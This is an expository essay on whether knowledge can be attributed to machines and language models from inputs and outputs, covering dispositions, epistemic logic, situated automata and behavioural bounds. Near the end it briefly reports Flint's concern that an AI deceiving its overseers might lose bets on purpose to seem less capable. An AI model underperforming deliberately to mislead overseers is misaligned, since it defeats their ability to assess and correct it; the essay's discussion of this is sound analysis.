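# Attributing knowledge to AI systems from their observable behaviour alone

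## The question, and the terms it needs

Attributing knowledge to an AI system from its observable behaviour means concluding that the system knows some fact only from its inputs and outputs. The problem is older than computers. Descartes thought that no machine could give a fitting answer to whatever anyone said in its presence. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, note that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now appear to challenge this view. Philosophers approach the problem through theories of knowledge and of mind, and computer scientists have had their own formal account since at least the 1980s.

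Suppose a waterworks runs one of its storage tanks with a sealed controller. The controller receives signals from the tank and typed questions from the staff, and it sends out typed answers and commands to the inlet valve. One evening an operator asks whether the tank is full. The controller replies that it is and shuts the valve, and the tank is in fact full. The operator cannot open the casing. She would like to go home and leave the controller in charge, but first she has to decide whether it knows that the tank is full or merely gave the right answer.

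Her problem contains three questions, and it is easy to answer one of them with an argument that belongs to another.

- What is it for the controller to know that the tank is full? This concerns the controller and its surroundings, whoever happens to be watching.
- What evidence would license an observer to say that it knows? An observer is whoever makes such a statement, with a given view of the system and given assumptions about it. The statement itself is an ascription.
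- Is the ascription literally true, or only a useful way of talking about signals and valves?

Knowing something is different from there being evidence that one knows it, much as truth is different from proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* gives the example of a coin that somebody flips and never checks. It may be true that the coin landed heads even if nobody can tell. Likewise, the controller might know something that no observer can establish, and an observer might have excellent grounds for attributing knowledge to the controller that it lacks.

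Still, how much behavioural evidence can establish depends on what knowing or believing is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) introduces an alien, Rudolfo, who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a party activist. Nobody has any idea what goes on inside his head, yet it seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points. Some philosophers hold that his believing this consists in his pattern of actual and potential behaviour. Others regard the pattern as a sign of something further, such as a stored representation of the fact. An observer who has established the whole pattern would still have to infer the belief on the second view, but not on the first.

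Whether ascriptions are literally true is a separate dispute. Some philosophers hold that beliefs are real, though less robustly real than mountains, and that ascribing a belief conveys something true about a pattern of behaviour. The same entry illustrates this with the equator. No red stripe runs through the Congo, but saying that a country is on the equator still conveys something true about its position. A harsher view is that beliefs do not exist and that we talk about them only because it is convenient. Millière and Buckner describe a fictionalist version for language models, in which attributing beliefs to them is a pretence that helps conversation and commits nobody to the beliefs' existence. The operator could accept a pretence that predicted the valve well enough, which is one reason why usefulness alone does not show that an ascription is true.

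### The record and the dispositions

"Behaviour" can mean what a system has received and done so far, or everything it would do, including under conditions that may never arise. What a system would do under given conditions is a disposition, and its full set of dispositions goes far beyond any finite record an observer could compile. A glass that spends its whole existence on a shelf is still fragile. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), nothing in an object's actual behaviour is ever necessary for it to have the dispositions it has.

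In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block defines a machine's disposition, as a first approximation, as a possibly infinite set of conditionals, each of which pairs an input with the output the machine would emit. He uses the idea to discuss the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. If one defines intelligence as passing the test, it becomes absurd to ask whether a machine that passed is really intelligent, or whether a machine that failed did so for some extraneous reason. Defining intelligence as the disposition to pass makes both questions sensible again, because a machine could pass by accident or fail despite having the disposition.

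Block's example of a misleading success is a program of about two hundred lines by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. It imitates a psychiatrist by searching the user's sentences for keywords and returning stock replies. If a user mentions their father, it may ask what else comes to mind when they think of him. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. People who set out to explore what the program can do are rarely fooled for long. A few lines of its conversation might match a real psychiatrist's word for word, even though the replies the two would go on to give have very little in common.

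Something outside an object can also hide a disposition the object has, or make it seem to have one it lacks. Packing material around a fragile glass masks its fragility by keeping it whole when somebody strikes it. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but if a man who hates styrofoam tears it apart when he hears it struck, it will seem fragile to anyone who looks only at blows and breakages. A dead electrical wire can have a device attached that detects an approaching conductor and makes the wire live before contact, so that the test produces the property it was meant to detect. Philosophers dispute how to describe these cases. Some say that the packed glass has lost the disposition to break when struck but kept the disposition to break when struck without packing. Whichever description is right, an observer has to specify the conditions under which the system would show the disposition she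 attributes to it.

Block draws a related distinction between a disposition and a capacity. A capacity is defined by what a system would do given certain inputs and internal states, not inputs alone. A paralysed person keeps the capacity to reply sensibly but lacks the disposition to do so. Similarly, a machine with blown fuses might have a capacity it can't exercise, and an intelligent machine might not act intelligently because its programming leads it to believe that doing so is against its interest. A missing or wrong answer is therefore weaker evidence of ignorance than it seems.

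Arguments that confuse a system's record with its dispositions fail, whether they rely on behavioural evidence or reject it. Suppose the controller correctly answered four hundred questions about the tank during a wet month in which the tank was always full. A box that prints "full" in reply to everything would have the same record. To infer from these answers what the controller would say about an empty tank, the operator needs a further premise about how varied the questions and conditions were. A sceptic makes the opposite mistake if he concludes from the identical records that behaviour can never settle what a system knows. He has shown only that this record does not settle it. To show more, he would need two systems with all the same dispositions but different knowledge, and whether such a pair could exist is a much harder question. Someone who thinks that believing consists in dispositions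 also cannot treat a transcript as if it were the dispositions themselves.

### Information, belief and knowledge

When a float in a water tank rises with the water and tips a switch, the switch's position carries information about the water level, in the sense that it varies reliably with the level. This does not require a mind. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets guide them downwards, away from surface water whose oxygen is toxic to them. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that the magnets represent where the benign water is, because their function is to indicate it. But he did not credit the bacteria with beliefs in the full sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought an organism with such beliefs needs many such systems, which must be integrated with one another, acquired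 partly through learning, and ready to guide what the organism does. He considered exactly how many systems it needs, and how integrated they must be, a matter of terminology.

*Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) briefly defines belief as the attitude we have when we regard something as true. A belief need not involve conscious thought at the time, since people believe that they have heads even when they aren't thinking about it. The plainest difference between belief and knowledge is that a belief can be false. Nobody knows that Hillary Clinton won the 2016 presidential election, because she did not win. The philosopher Allan Hazlett argues from the way people talk ("everyone knew she would win") that "knows" does not require truth. Most epistemologists treat such sentences as exaggeration, and the following sections adopt their view.

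Knowledge requires truth, so whether a machine knows something can depend on facts outside the machine. Suppose that the float jams in its high position and the tank drains overnight. The controller still receives the same signal, so it gives the same answer and keeps the valve shut. If it believed in the evening that the tank was full, it presumably still believes so in the morning, but it cannot know it, since the tank is empty. Examining the controller alone, however thoroughly, would not show that the tank had drained. An observer who says the controller knows the tank is full is also making a claim about the tank, so she needs some way to check the tank.

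True belief does not seem to be enough either. Someone who becomes convinced for no reason that a coin will land tails does not know that it will, even if it does. The traditional analysis therefore adds that the belief must be justified, but few philosophers now think that justified true belief is enough. A later section discusses what else knowledge might require and whether a machine could have it. In ordinary talk the standard is often lower. A teacher who wants to find out how many pupils know the capital of Austria may just count those who answer "Vienna". Some philosophers accept this as a separate, weak sense of "know" that requires only true belief, while others call it loose talk. People can easily disagree about whether a machine "knows" something because they have different standards in mind.

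### What a knower cannot tell apart

Another way to think about knowledge starts from the possibilities a knower can rule out. The logician Jaakko Hintikka developed it in a 1962 book, and Rendsvig and Symons (2019), in *Epistemic Logic*, explain it with a woman called Zoe and her yard. The yard may contain a hen, a dog, both or neither, which makes four possible worlds. In fact there is a hen and no dog. Zoe cannot see the yard, but she has sharp hearing. The hen clucks constantly, and the dog would not bark even if it were there. What she hears rules out the two worlds without a hen, but she cannot tell whether the hen is alone or with the dog. She knows there is a hen because both remaining worlds contain one, but she does not know whether there is a dog because only one of them does.

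Two features of the example matter for machines. First, it mentions only which situations Zoe's information lets her distinguish, not what she feels, says or consciously thinks. Second, whether she knows depends on which worlds we include at the start. If we had included one where a neighbour plays recordings of hens, the clucking would no longer rule out an empty yard, and Zoe would not know that there was a hen in it. Rendsvig and Symons warn that this kind of knowledge has very stringent requirements, because it has to rule out every possibility of error among the worlds under consideration.

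For a machine, histories take the place of worlds. A history, which computer scientists also call a run, is one complete way the machine and its environment could develop over time. The machine's local state is everything inside it at a given moment that can affect what it does next. If the controller would be in the same local state in two histories, one with a full tank and one with a jammed float and an empty tank, nothing inside it distinguishes them. On this account, the controller knows that the tank is full if, in every history, the tank is full whenever the controller is in its current local state. The next section makes this definition exact. The operator cannot see the local state. She has at most the input history, which is the sequence of inputs the controller has received so far, and a list of what it did in response.

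### Language models, and how far one can see into them

A language model is an artificial neural network, a computer system that learns its task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The network consists of layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a number called a weight. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by the weights on their connections, adds the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes on the result. The numbers the units produce while processing an input are called activations. During training, an algorithm measures the network's error on one example after another, often billions of them, and adjusts the weights slightly each time to reduce it. After training, the weights usually stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

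A language model learns from text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network learns to give each possible next token a probability based on the tokens before it, so after "To be or not to" it may give "be" the highest probability. To write a reply, the software chooses a token, appends it and runs the network again on the longer text. Nearly all current models are transformers, in which each layer updates the numbers representing a token by using those for other tokens in the text. This lets the model connect a pronoun with its noun, for instance. After this training, developers train the network further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its replies, so that it answers questions instead of just continuing text.

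A model's local state during a conversation thus includes its weights, the text so far and the resulting activations, plus any memory that the surrounding software keeps for it. The software usually picks each token partly at random, so a single answer is one sample from the model's disposition, which is a probability distribution over many answers. Millière and Buckner also distinguish performance on a task from underlying competence, as cognitive scientists have long done for people and animals. A model may do well on a test because its training text contained the questions or similar ones, or do badly because of some difficulty unrelated to the ability being tested. They also warn that training a network to predict tokens does not show that predicting tokens is all it does.

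The controller's casing keeps its operator from seeing inside, but anyone who holds a language model's weights can copy out every weight and every activation while it runs. Customers who reach a model over the internet usually see only the text. Even with full access, the numbers are hard to interpret because no engineer assigned them meanings. Researchers can work out what some of the patterns stand for by experiment, and in this sense the internals are partly readable.

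A sentence that opens "The keys to the cabinet" needs the verb "are", not "is". To find out whether the network registers that the subject is plural, a researcher can train a probe, a small classifier that tries to tell singular subjects from plural ones using the network's activations. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations carry the information, but the network might not use it. So the researcher also removes the information about number from the activations, leaving the rest as intact as possible, and checks whether the network starts to get verbs wrong. Philosophers usually also require that a pattern of activations can be mistaken before they call it a representation. That requires a fact about what the pattern is supposed to indicate, which many of them look for in the training that produced it.

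## Knowledge as what holds in every history compatible with a machine's state

*Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics* (Rosenschein, 1985) contrasts two accounts of what it takes for a machine to know something. On the account that prevailed at the time, a machine knows a fact if its state contains a sentence of a formal language that expresses the fact, or other sentences from which the fact follows by the rules of a suitable logic. Rosenschein called this the interpreted-symbolic-structure approach. A waterworks controller of this kind would have a line such as FULL(TANK) in its memory, or a few lines that together entail it. The line has a connection with water only if a person interprets it that way.

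Rosenschein thought this a very limited conception of machine knowledge. His alternative, the situated-automata approach, defines a machine's knowledge by how its state relates to the state of its environment over time. An automaton is a machine that passes from one state to another, and it is "situated" because the analysis includes its surroundings. A person still uses logic to describe the machine, but the machine itself may contain no sentences. A device made of a float, a switch and a relay could know that a tank is full, provided the switch is up only when the tank is full.

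In *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties*, Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986) applied the idea to digital circuits. They began with single gates and delays, treated each component as an agent, and traced how information flows from one to the next. They also introduced Rex, a language for building machines whose informational properties a designer can prove. According to *Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, a page on the Oxford computer science department's website, the designer writes in a logic of knowledge what the machine should know, then compiles this specification into a circuit. The circuit contains no symbolic expressions and responds within a time limit that the designer can prove in advance.

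The two accounts give different results when something breaks. If the float jams and the tank drains, a controller that stores sentences still has FULL(TANK) in its memory, so by Rosenschein's description of the older account it would still count as knowing that the tank is full, which is false. In this respect, stored sentences are more like beliefs. On the correlation account, once the switch can be up while the tank is empty, the switch being up no longer amounts to knowledge that the tank is full, even when the tank is full.

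### The formal model

Fagin, Halpern and Vardi gave the correlational account an exact form in *What Can Machines Know?* (1986; journal version 1992). Their model covers a system of several components, which may be sensors, computer processes, robots or people. The model has four parts.

- An environment state is a complete description of whatever the components gather information about, such as the weather.
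- Each component has a local state at every moment.
- A global state consists of the environment state together with the local states of all the components.
- A run, or history, assigns a global state to each of the times 0, 1, 2 and so on. A point is a particular time in a particular history.

The system is simply the set of its histories. Two points are indistinguishable to a component if its local state is the same at both. The definition of knowledge then takes one line:

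> A component knows p at a point if and only if p is true at every point, in every history of the system, where the component has the same local state.

The matching points can fall at different times. A component without a clock may be in the same local state at noon in one history and at midnight in another, and it then knows only what holds at both points. Fagin and his co-authors also keep the environment state fixed throughout each history. A tank's level changes over time, but one can still apply the model to a reading taken at a particular time by including that time in the fact, as in "the tank was full at nine this evening".

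They describe this notion of knowledge as external. A designer uses it to reason about the system from outside, for example to establish that a process will not act until it has the information it needs. A component cannot consult it to answer questions.

Having the same local state is an equivalence relation, because every point shares its local state with itself, the sharing is mutual, and two points that share a local state with a third also share it with each other. The relation therefore divides the system's points into separate groups, called cells, one for each local state the machine can be in. A machine knows p when p is true throughout its present cell, and several principles follow almost immediately.

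- *Truth.* If a machine knows p, then p is true, because the point where the machine actually is lies in its own cell.
- *Closure.* If a machine knows p and knows that p implies q, it knows q. Both hold at every point in the cell, so q does too. This step would work for any group of points, however one had formed it.
- *Positive introspection.* If a machine knows p, it knows that it knows p. All the points in a cell have the same cell, so a machine that knows p at one of them knows p at all of them.
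- *Negative introspection.* If a machine does not know p, it knows that it does not. The cell contains a point where p is false, and that point is in the cell of every other point there.

These principles, together with ordinary logic and the rule that a machine knows whatever is true in all systems, make up a logic called S5. If the system is unrestricted, S5 proves exactly the statements of this kind that hold in every system. Rosenschein and Kaelbling had already noted that a machine can satisfy S5 without storing any formulas.

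"Introspection" is a misleading word here, because a float switch satisfies both introspection principles without examining itself. For people, negative introspection looks plainly false. Somebody wrongly convinced that the tank is full does not know that it is full, but does not know that they lack this knowledge. Fagin and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers object to S5 as a model of human knowledge, particularly to closure and negative introspection. They reply that neither is controversial when knowledge means only the information a state carries. The principle of truth holds only if the actual history is one of the histories in the system. If an observer leaves out histories in which the float jams, and it then jams, she may say that the controller knows something false.

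### A sensor in the garden

Suppose a machine's only contact with a garden is a sensor that reads "wet" if it is raining or a sprinkler is running, and "dry" otherwise. The machine's local state is the reading. There are four possible histories.

| History | Rain | Sprinkler | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | wet |
| B | no | yes | wet |
| C | yes | yes | wet |
| D | no | no | dry |

If history A is the actual one, it is raining, the sprinkler is off, and the machine is in the state "wet". The machine would also be in that state if B or C were actual. In all three histories, it is raining or the sprinkler is running, so the machine knows "rain or sprinkler". It does not know "rain", because it is not raining in B. By negative introspection, it also knows that it does not know "rain". Only D is compatible with the state "dry", so in that state the machine knows that it is not raining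 and the sprinkler is off.

If the two histories in which the sprinkler runs are ruled out, perhaps because the garden has no sprinkler, only A and D remain. The sensor reads "wet" only in A, so the machine now knows that it is raining, even though its wiring, its reading and the weather are the same as before. An engineer could therefore make the original machine know about rain either by fitting a better sensor or by removing the sprinkler.

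The example of Zoe's hen in the previous section depended on the list of possible worlds in the same way. Fischer and Immerman (1985), in *Foundations of Knowledge for Distributed Systems*, found that restricting attention to different sets of global states produces different definitions of knowledge, with fundamentally different properties. "The machine knows that it is raining" is therefore incomplete until somebody says which histories count as possible. A later section discusses who should decide that. For plain facts about the surroundings, removing histories other than the actual one can add to what a machine knows but cannot take any of it away.

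### Alice and Bob

S5 permits some states of knowledge that certain systems can never reach. *What Can Machines Know?* gives an example with two robots, Alice and Bob, and a fact p that completely describes the relevant part of the world. If only the weather in San Francisco matters, p could be "it is raining in San Francisco". Alice does not know whether p is true, but she knows that if p is true, Bob knows it, and that if p is false, Bob does not know that it is false.

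This is consistent with S5. But suppose the robots begin by observing the weather independently, then exchange honest messages, and never forget anything. If p were false, neither of them would know p, so Bob could truthfully tell Alice "I don't know p". Alice knows that Bob would know p if it were true, so she would conclude that p is false. They would then have learned something about the weather just by talking, although neither had any information about it beforehand, which is impossible. So p must be true. The same reasoning applies in every situation where Alice has the same information, so she knows p, which contradicts our starting assumption that she doesn't.

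Fagin and colleagues then describe three situations in which Alice does reach this state.

In one of them, p is "the communication line between us is up". The line is up, Alice sends "Hello", and Bob receives it, so Bob knows p. Alice has no confirmation, so she does not know p. But she knows that if the line is up, Bob has her message and knows the line is up. She also knows that if it is down, Bob has heard nothing and cannot tell whether the line is down or she never sent anything. This is the supposedly impossible state. The proof fails because it relied on Bob sending Alice a message, and no message could reach her if the line were down.

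The proof still fails if Bob has a separate, perfectly reliable line back to Alice and p concerns only the line from Alice to Bob. Bob's "I don't know p" would then get through, but Alice reaches the same state anyway, because the robots can now learn about p even though neither had any information about it beforehand. When "Hello" arrives, Bob learns that the line is up.

The remaining situation depends on forgetting. Alice knows that if Bob learns that p is true he will never forget it, but that if he learns that p is false he might forget it. p is true, and Bob knows it. He sends Alice an honest message that he knows whether p is true, and then another that he does not know p to be false. Alice can conclude only that Bob either knows p to be true or has forgotten that it is false.

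The impossibility proof rests on three formal assumptions, which don't match the three stories one for one. The first, that knowledge is cumulative (the robots never forget), fails in the story about forgetting. The second is that the environment has no effect on how the system moves from state to state. This fails in both stories about communication lines, since whether a line is up affects what can happen next. The third is that the environment determines which starting states are possible for each robot, and that any combination of those states can occur together. It would fail if only one of two sensors could ever make a certain observation. When all three assumptions hold, Alice cannot reach the state. If any one is dropped and the other two hold, every state of knowledge that S5 allows is attainable in some system.

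The contradiction comes from a property that the assumptions together imply, which Fagin and his co-authors call the pasting condition. If the robots' local states at some point are each compatible with a certain environment, then some point combines that environment with both local states. Alice considers it possible that p is false, so her cell contains a point where it is false. Bob does not know at that point that p is false, so his local state is compatible with p being true, and so is Alice's. By the pasting condition, there is a point where both robots are in these same local states and p is true. Bob does not know p at that point, because he would be in the same state if p were false. But Alice's state was supposed to guarantee that if p is true, Bob knows it. In the story of the single line, the missing point is one where the line is up, Alice has sent her message and Bob has heard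 nothing. A working line rules this out, which is why Alice can reach that state in the story.

An observer who knows enough about how a system works can therefore sometimes reject an ascription before seeing any behaviour. A logic that fits every system can also mislead her, because the system she is studying may obey further laws. For instance, if a system satisfies the three assumptions and is also deterministic, its knowledge obeys an additional axiom.

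### How much the machine remembers

Suppose that the sprinkler is back, and that it runs at most once a day for half an hour. The sensor takes a reading every hour, and the last three readings, all from today, were "wet". The garden machine keeps only the latest reading, so it knows no more than "rain or sprinkler". A machine that has kept all three readings, with their times, knows that it has rained today, because the sprinkler can account for at most one of them. Both machines have the same sensor, but fewer histories are compatible with the second machine's state.

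Researchers define perfect memory in more than one way. Fagin and colleagues call knowledge cumulative if a machine's local state always determines the sequence of local states it has passed through, ignoring consecutive repetitions. A machine that recorded only changes, such as "dry, then wet", could meet this definition without being able to tell three wet readings from one. Barrière, Maubert and colleagues (2018), in *Changing Observations in Epistemic Temporal Logic*, use a stricter notion, synchronous perfect recall. Under it, an agent confuses two histories only if they have the same length and looked the same to it at every moment, so it would know how long the wet spell had lasted.

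Barrière and colleagues also give an example in which a user learns a secret by remembering what she saw earlier. A computer system has two levels of security clearance, which show the user different things, and neither level ever reveals the secret on its own. The user starts on the first level. After two steps, what she sees is compatible with three states of the system, but she remembers enough from the previous step to rule out one of them. The secret holds in only one of the remaining two. She then switches to the other level, where what she sees is compatible only with the state where the secret holds and the state she has already ruled out, so she knows the secret. A user who had forgotten the earlier steps would see the same screen and not know it. The designers should therefore forbid users to change clearance.

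Nobody can build a machine that remembers everything indefinitely, since in general it would need unlimited memory. For this reason *What Can Machines Know?* uses a finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of local states, as the standard example of a machine that forgets. Perfect memory is a less unrealistic idealisation than it sounds, because a machine whose interactions are limited needs only enough memory to store them. Barrière and colleagues point out that a machine can often manage with much less, by tracking only which states the system could currently be in and updating that set at each step. The garden machine, for example, could discard its readings and keep a single note that it has rained today. A language model resembles the machine that remembers everything until the conversation outgrows the amount of text it can process.

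Memory also makes the outsider's job harder. Given a model of a system, a computer can check whether a statement about knowledge and time holds in it. When agents have perfect recall, each extra layer of knowledge in the statement ("Alice knows that Bob knows that ...") greatly increases the computation the known methods need, much more than when agents have no memory.

### Knowing all the consequences

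By closure, a machine that knows the rules of chess and the position on the board also knows whether White can force a win, since that follows from the rules and the position. A theorem is true in every history, so on this definition every machine, even the float switch, knows every theorem. Philosophers and logicians call this the problem of logical omniscience.

The usual reply distinguishes the information in a machine's state from the facts the machine can work out and use. Pucella's *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* calls these implicit and explicit knowledge. Of Rosenschein's two approaches, it connects situated automata with implicit knowledge and treats stored sentences as one form of explicit knowledge. There is no standard theory of explicit knowledge, but Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi proposed a very general one in 1994. They give each agent a knowledge algorithm,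 which it uses to establish whether it knows a given fact, and the agent explicitly knows what the algorithm establishes. An agent with a poor chess algorithm can explicitly know the rules and the position without explicitly knowing who wins.

Pucella considers algorithms in which an agent applies a fixed set of deduction rules to its observations, which it can read off its own local state. His main example is a spy who intercepts encrypted messages. The spy possesses any message he has received. If he possesses an encrypted message and the key that decrypts it, he possesses its contents, and if he possesses two messages joined together, he possesses each of them. Suppose he intercepts an encrypted secret that key A decrypts, an encrypted copy of key A that key B decrypts, and key B itself. He can use key B to recover key A, then use key A to recover the secret. Without key B, he can't derive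 the secret using these rules.

The definition in terms of histories implies, strangely, that a spy can know the secret without that key. With many forms of encryption, only one message could have produced a given encrypted text under a given published key. A spy who holds the text and the published key is then in his present state only in histories where the secret is what it actually is, so he implicitly knows it, even if decoding the text would take him a million years. Implicit knowledge is therefore the wrong notion for judging whether a secret is safe, but it is still useful for describing the system as a whole. For instance, a designer may want to guarantee that the sender implicitly knows that the spy cannot explicitly know the secret. Pucella's logic can express this because it contains both notions.

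Explicit knowledge also has drawbacks. If theorists allow any algorithm, there are almost no general laws about what agents explicitly know, so they must first restrict the algorithms. A second problem is that knowledge algorithms can give wrong answers. Pucella concedes that what they provide is arguably belief, though he keeps the word "knowledge" to match earlier work. An observer can avoid this problem by requiring that the fact hold in every history compatible with the machine's state and that the machine have a procedure that can reach it. This definition depends on what the machine can compute as well as on the histories, and two machines whose states carry the same information may differ in what they can compute.

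### When everything knows something

The definition also attributes knowledge to too many things. A brick next to the sensor in the garden is wet in exactly the same three histories, so it too knows "rain or sprinkler". If there is no sprinkler, the brick knows that it is raining, even though it can't do anything with this information.

*The accumulation of knowledge* (Flint, 2021), a series of essays written with AI safety in mind, raises a closely related objection. Flint wanted to say what it means, physically, for knowledge to build up in a region of the world. One definition he tried used mutual information, which measures how much learning the state of one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the garden example, if the four histories are equally likely, an observer starts with one bit of uncertainty about rain, the same as for a coin toss. Three times in four the sensor reads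 "wet", which makes the probability of rain two thirds and leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty. Otherwise it reads "dry" and leaves none. The average uncertainty left is about 0.69 bits, so the reading and the rain share about 0.31 bits of mutual information. The definition in terms of histories is stricter, because under it a machine in the state "wet" does not know that it is raining, however likely rain may be.

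Flint objected that almost everything shares some mutual information with almost everything else. Rohin Shah, then a researcher at DeepMind, used a rock as an example when he summarised the series, first in a comment under its opening essay, *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, and later in his Alignment Newsletter. Light falls on the rock and alters individual electrons in it, so the rock ends up with a great deal of information about whatever the light came from. In the newsletter, Shah gave no opinion on whether Flint was right.

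The stricter definition has the same problem, even though it demands a correlation with no exceptions. The more finely one describes the rock's local state, the fewer other histories contain a rock in exactly that state. If the description includes every electron, there may be no other such histories. The rock's cell would then contain only the actual point, and the rock would know everything that is true there, including who won last night's football match. The definition gives sensible results for a sensor with two readings partly because someone has already decided that only the two readings count.

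A commenter on Flint's essay, duck_master, accepted the result. On this view, what an object knows depends on the level at which one describes it. The rock described down to its particles knows a great deal about human affairs, because someone could in principle recover those facts from it, while the rock described as an ordinary lump of stone knows only roughly what it is made of and how it formed. This view is consistent, and it suits a designer who is asking what information is available at some point in a circuit. But Flint wanted to be able to find out whether a robot vacuum cleaner had acquired a sophisticated understanding of human psychology, because if it had, he might switch it off. Recordings of people stored in its memory would worry him less, even if someone could work out such an understanding from them, because he was looking for information that is ready to guide action.

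A coarser level of description does not supply this. Flint also considered counting only the information in a system's high-level states, such as the ones and zeros in a computer. By that measure, a video camera that never stops recording would accumulate far more knowledge than a person, though the person can do much more with what they see. He tried requiring that the information influence action, but this excluded too much. A ship that charts a coastline and sinks before anyone uses the chart would not count, though it seems to have gained knowledge and then lost it. One commenter disagreed and thought it was enough to say that the ship had acquired information. Flint answered that a vacuum cleaner with a detailed model of human psychology would concern him even if it never acted on the model.

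The distinction between a record and a disposition helps with the ship. Its crew would have steered by the chart if they had survived, even if the storm was certain to sink them. The rock has no comparable disposition, because nothing it would do depends on the information its electrons carry about human affairs. But this approach requires one to say which conditions to consider and what counts as using the information, which the definition in terms of histories did not. In *Semantic information and the network theory of account* (2010), the philosopher Luciano Floridi argues instead that information becomes knowledge if and only if it belongs to a network of questions and answers that correctly accounts for it. A rock fails that test too, and presumably so does a float switch.

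Possible-history knowledge is therefore best understood as an upper limit on what a machine knows. If the controller would be in the same local state whether the tank was full or empty, and both histories are possible, then no amount of reasoning could tell it that the tank is full. If its state does rule out an empty tank, it has the information but may not be able to use it. An observer might try to test whether it can by asking the machine questions or offering it bets. In his reply to duck_master, Flint agreed that bets are a good measure where they are available, but doubted that one could rely on them with an AI that might be deceiving its overseers. Such a system could lose money on purpose to seem less intelligent than it is.

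## What inputs and outputs settle when the state is hidden

Possible-history knowledge depends on a machine's local state, which the waterworks operator cannot see. Suppose she has a list of every input the controller has received since it was switched on, and a complete account of what it would do after any further inputs. She can then work out part of what the controller knows, because its behaviour restricts what its hidden states could be.

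The reasoning depends on the assumptions that the controller is deterministic and that it starts in the same state in every history. Deterministic means that the controller's state determines its output, and that its state and the next input together determine its next state. If the controller has a clock, each tick counts as an input.

Two input histories are behaviourally equivalent if the machine gives the same output after both and continues to do so whenever the same inputs follow each. This relation sorts all possible input histories into classes. In the 1950s, John Myhill and Anil Nerode used relations of this kind to show that a machine with a finite number of states can produce exactly the behaviours that have finitely many classes. A later section describes tests of neural networks that researchers have since built on the same idea.

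### Two bounds

If two input histories leave the machine in the same state, the same further inputs will produce the same outputs after either one, so the histories are equivalent. Inequivalent histories must therefore leave it in different states, whatever its internal design. Now suppose a fact p is true at every point where the input history is equivalent to the actual one. Those points include every point where the machine is in its present state, so the machine knows p. The facts identified this way are a lower bound on what the machine knows.

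Inputs also set an upper bound on what a machine can know. A deterministic machine that always starts in the same state cannot know anything that its whole input history leaves open, because that history determines its current state. If it has received the same inputs at two points, and p is true at one and false at the other, it is in the same state at both and knows p at neither.

The two arguments place the machine's cell, the set of points at which it is in its present state, between two sets that the operator can work out for herself:

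> points with the same input history ⊆ points with the same local state ⊆ points with an equivalent input history

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in one set is also in the next. Behaviour does not settle whether the system knows p when p is true at every point with exactly the same input history but false at some point with an equivalent input history.

Without more evidence, the operator cannot improve on either bound, because each is reached by some machine with the observed behaviour. *Automata Minimization* (Colcombet and Petrişan, 2017) gives a very general account of the smallest machine with a given behaviour. One can take any machine with that behaviour, discard the states it can never reach, and merge the states that no future inputs could tell apart. These steps can be done in either order, and they produce the same minimal machine from any starting machine. In the simple case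 considered here, the minimal machine has one state for each class of equivalent input histories, so it knows only what the lower bound guarantees. A machine with a separate state for every input history can have the same behaviour and reaches the upper bound.

*Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) compares different ways to define a processor's view, which is what its knowledge rests on. If the view is the processor's complete history, the processor knows at least as many plain facts about the system as it would on any other view. If the view is the same at every point, the processor knows only what is true at every point. A box that prints "full" in reply to everything could be at either extreme, as far as its behaviour can show. All its input histories are equivalent, so the lower bound on its knowledge includes only what is true everywhere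 in the system, even though the box may keep a perfect record of the tank.

### The parity box

Suppose a sealed box receives 0s and 1s, one at a time, and lights a lamp whenever it has received an odd number of 1s. One design has two states, "even" and "odd", and switches between them at each 1. Another stores every bit and recounts the 1s whenever a new bit arrives. The table shows the results for four possible sequences.

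| Inputs so far | Lamp | State of the two-state box | State of the storing box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1 | off | even | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | off | even | 1, 1, 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | on | odd | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | on | odd | 1, 1, 1 |

The boxes behave identically for any sequence of bits, however long. Input histories fall into two equivalence classes, those with an even number of 1s and those with an odd number, so the lower bound guarantees that both boxes know the parity. After the inputs 1, 0, 1, the storing box also knows that the third bit was 1, but the two-state box does not, since it would be in the same state after 1, 1, 0. It does not even know that there has been a third bit, because it also starts in that state.

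If knowledge is possible-history knowledge, the two parity boxes have all the same dispositions but different knowledge, so they are the pair that the sceptic in the first section needed. Their behaviour still settles some of what they know, because every box with this behaviour knows the parity.

Ritsuka and Rudie (2021), in *Do What You Know*, use a similar pair for a practical purpose. They study industrial systems in which several supervisors each see only some of the events and must jointly decide which events to allow. They take a model of the system and build a second one that generates exactly the same sequences of events, but whose states also record what each supervisor could infer from what it has seen. Even someone who saw every event could not tell which model produced them.

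Whether the storing box knows more than the two-state box depends on what counts as its local state. If a local state includes only what can affect later outputs, it excludes the individual bits, because only the parity ever reaches the lamp. Both boxes then have the same two local states, the lower bound is exact, and behaviour is enough to determine what each box knows. Computer scientists usually define the state more broadly. In *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, Moses (2016) gives the rule of thumb that it should contain whatever local information the agent may use in deciding what to do, and he allows it to be the complete contents of the agent's memory. It is unclear how broadly to read "may use". The storing box will never use the third bit as it is now built, but a technician could add a second lamp to display it, which she could not do with the two-state box because it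 no longer has the bit.

Possible-history knowledge always depends on which histories are possible, so the bounds do too. If the box always receives exactly three bits, and the first two are always 0, the lamp comes on only when the third bit is 1. Then even the two-state box knows the third bit when its lamp is lit.

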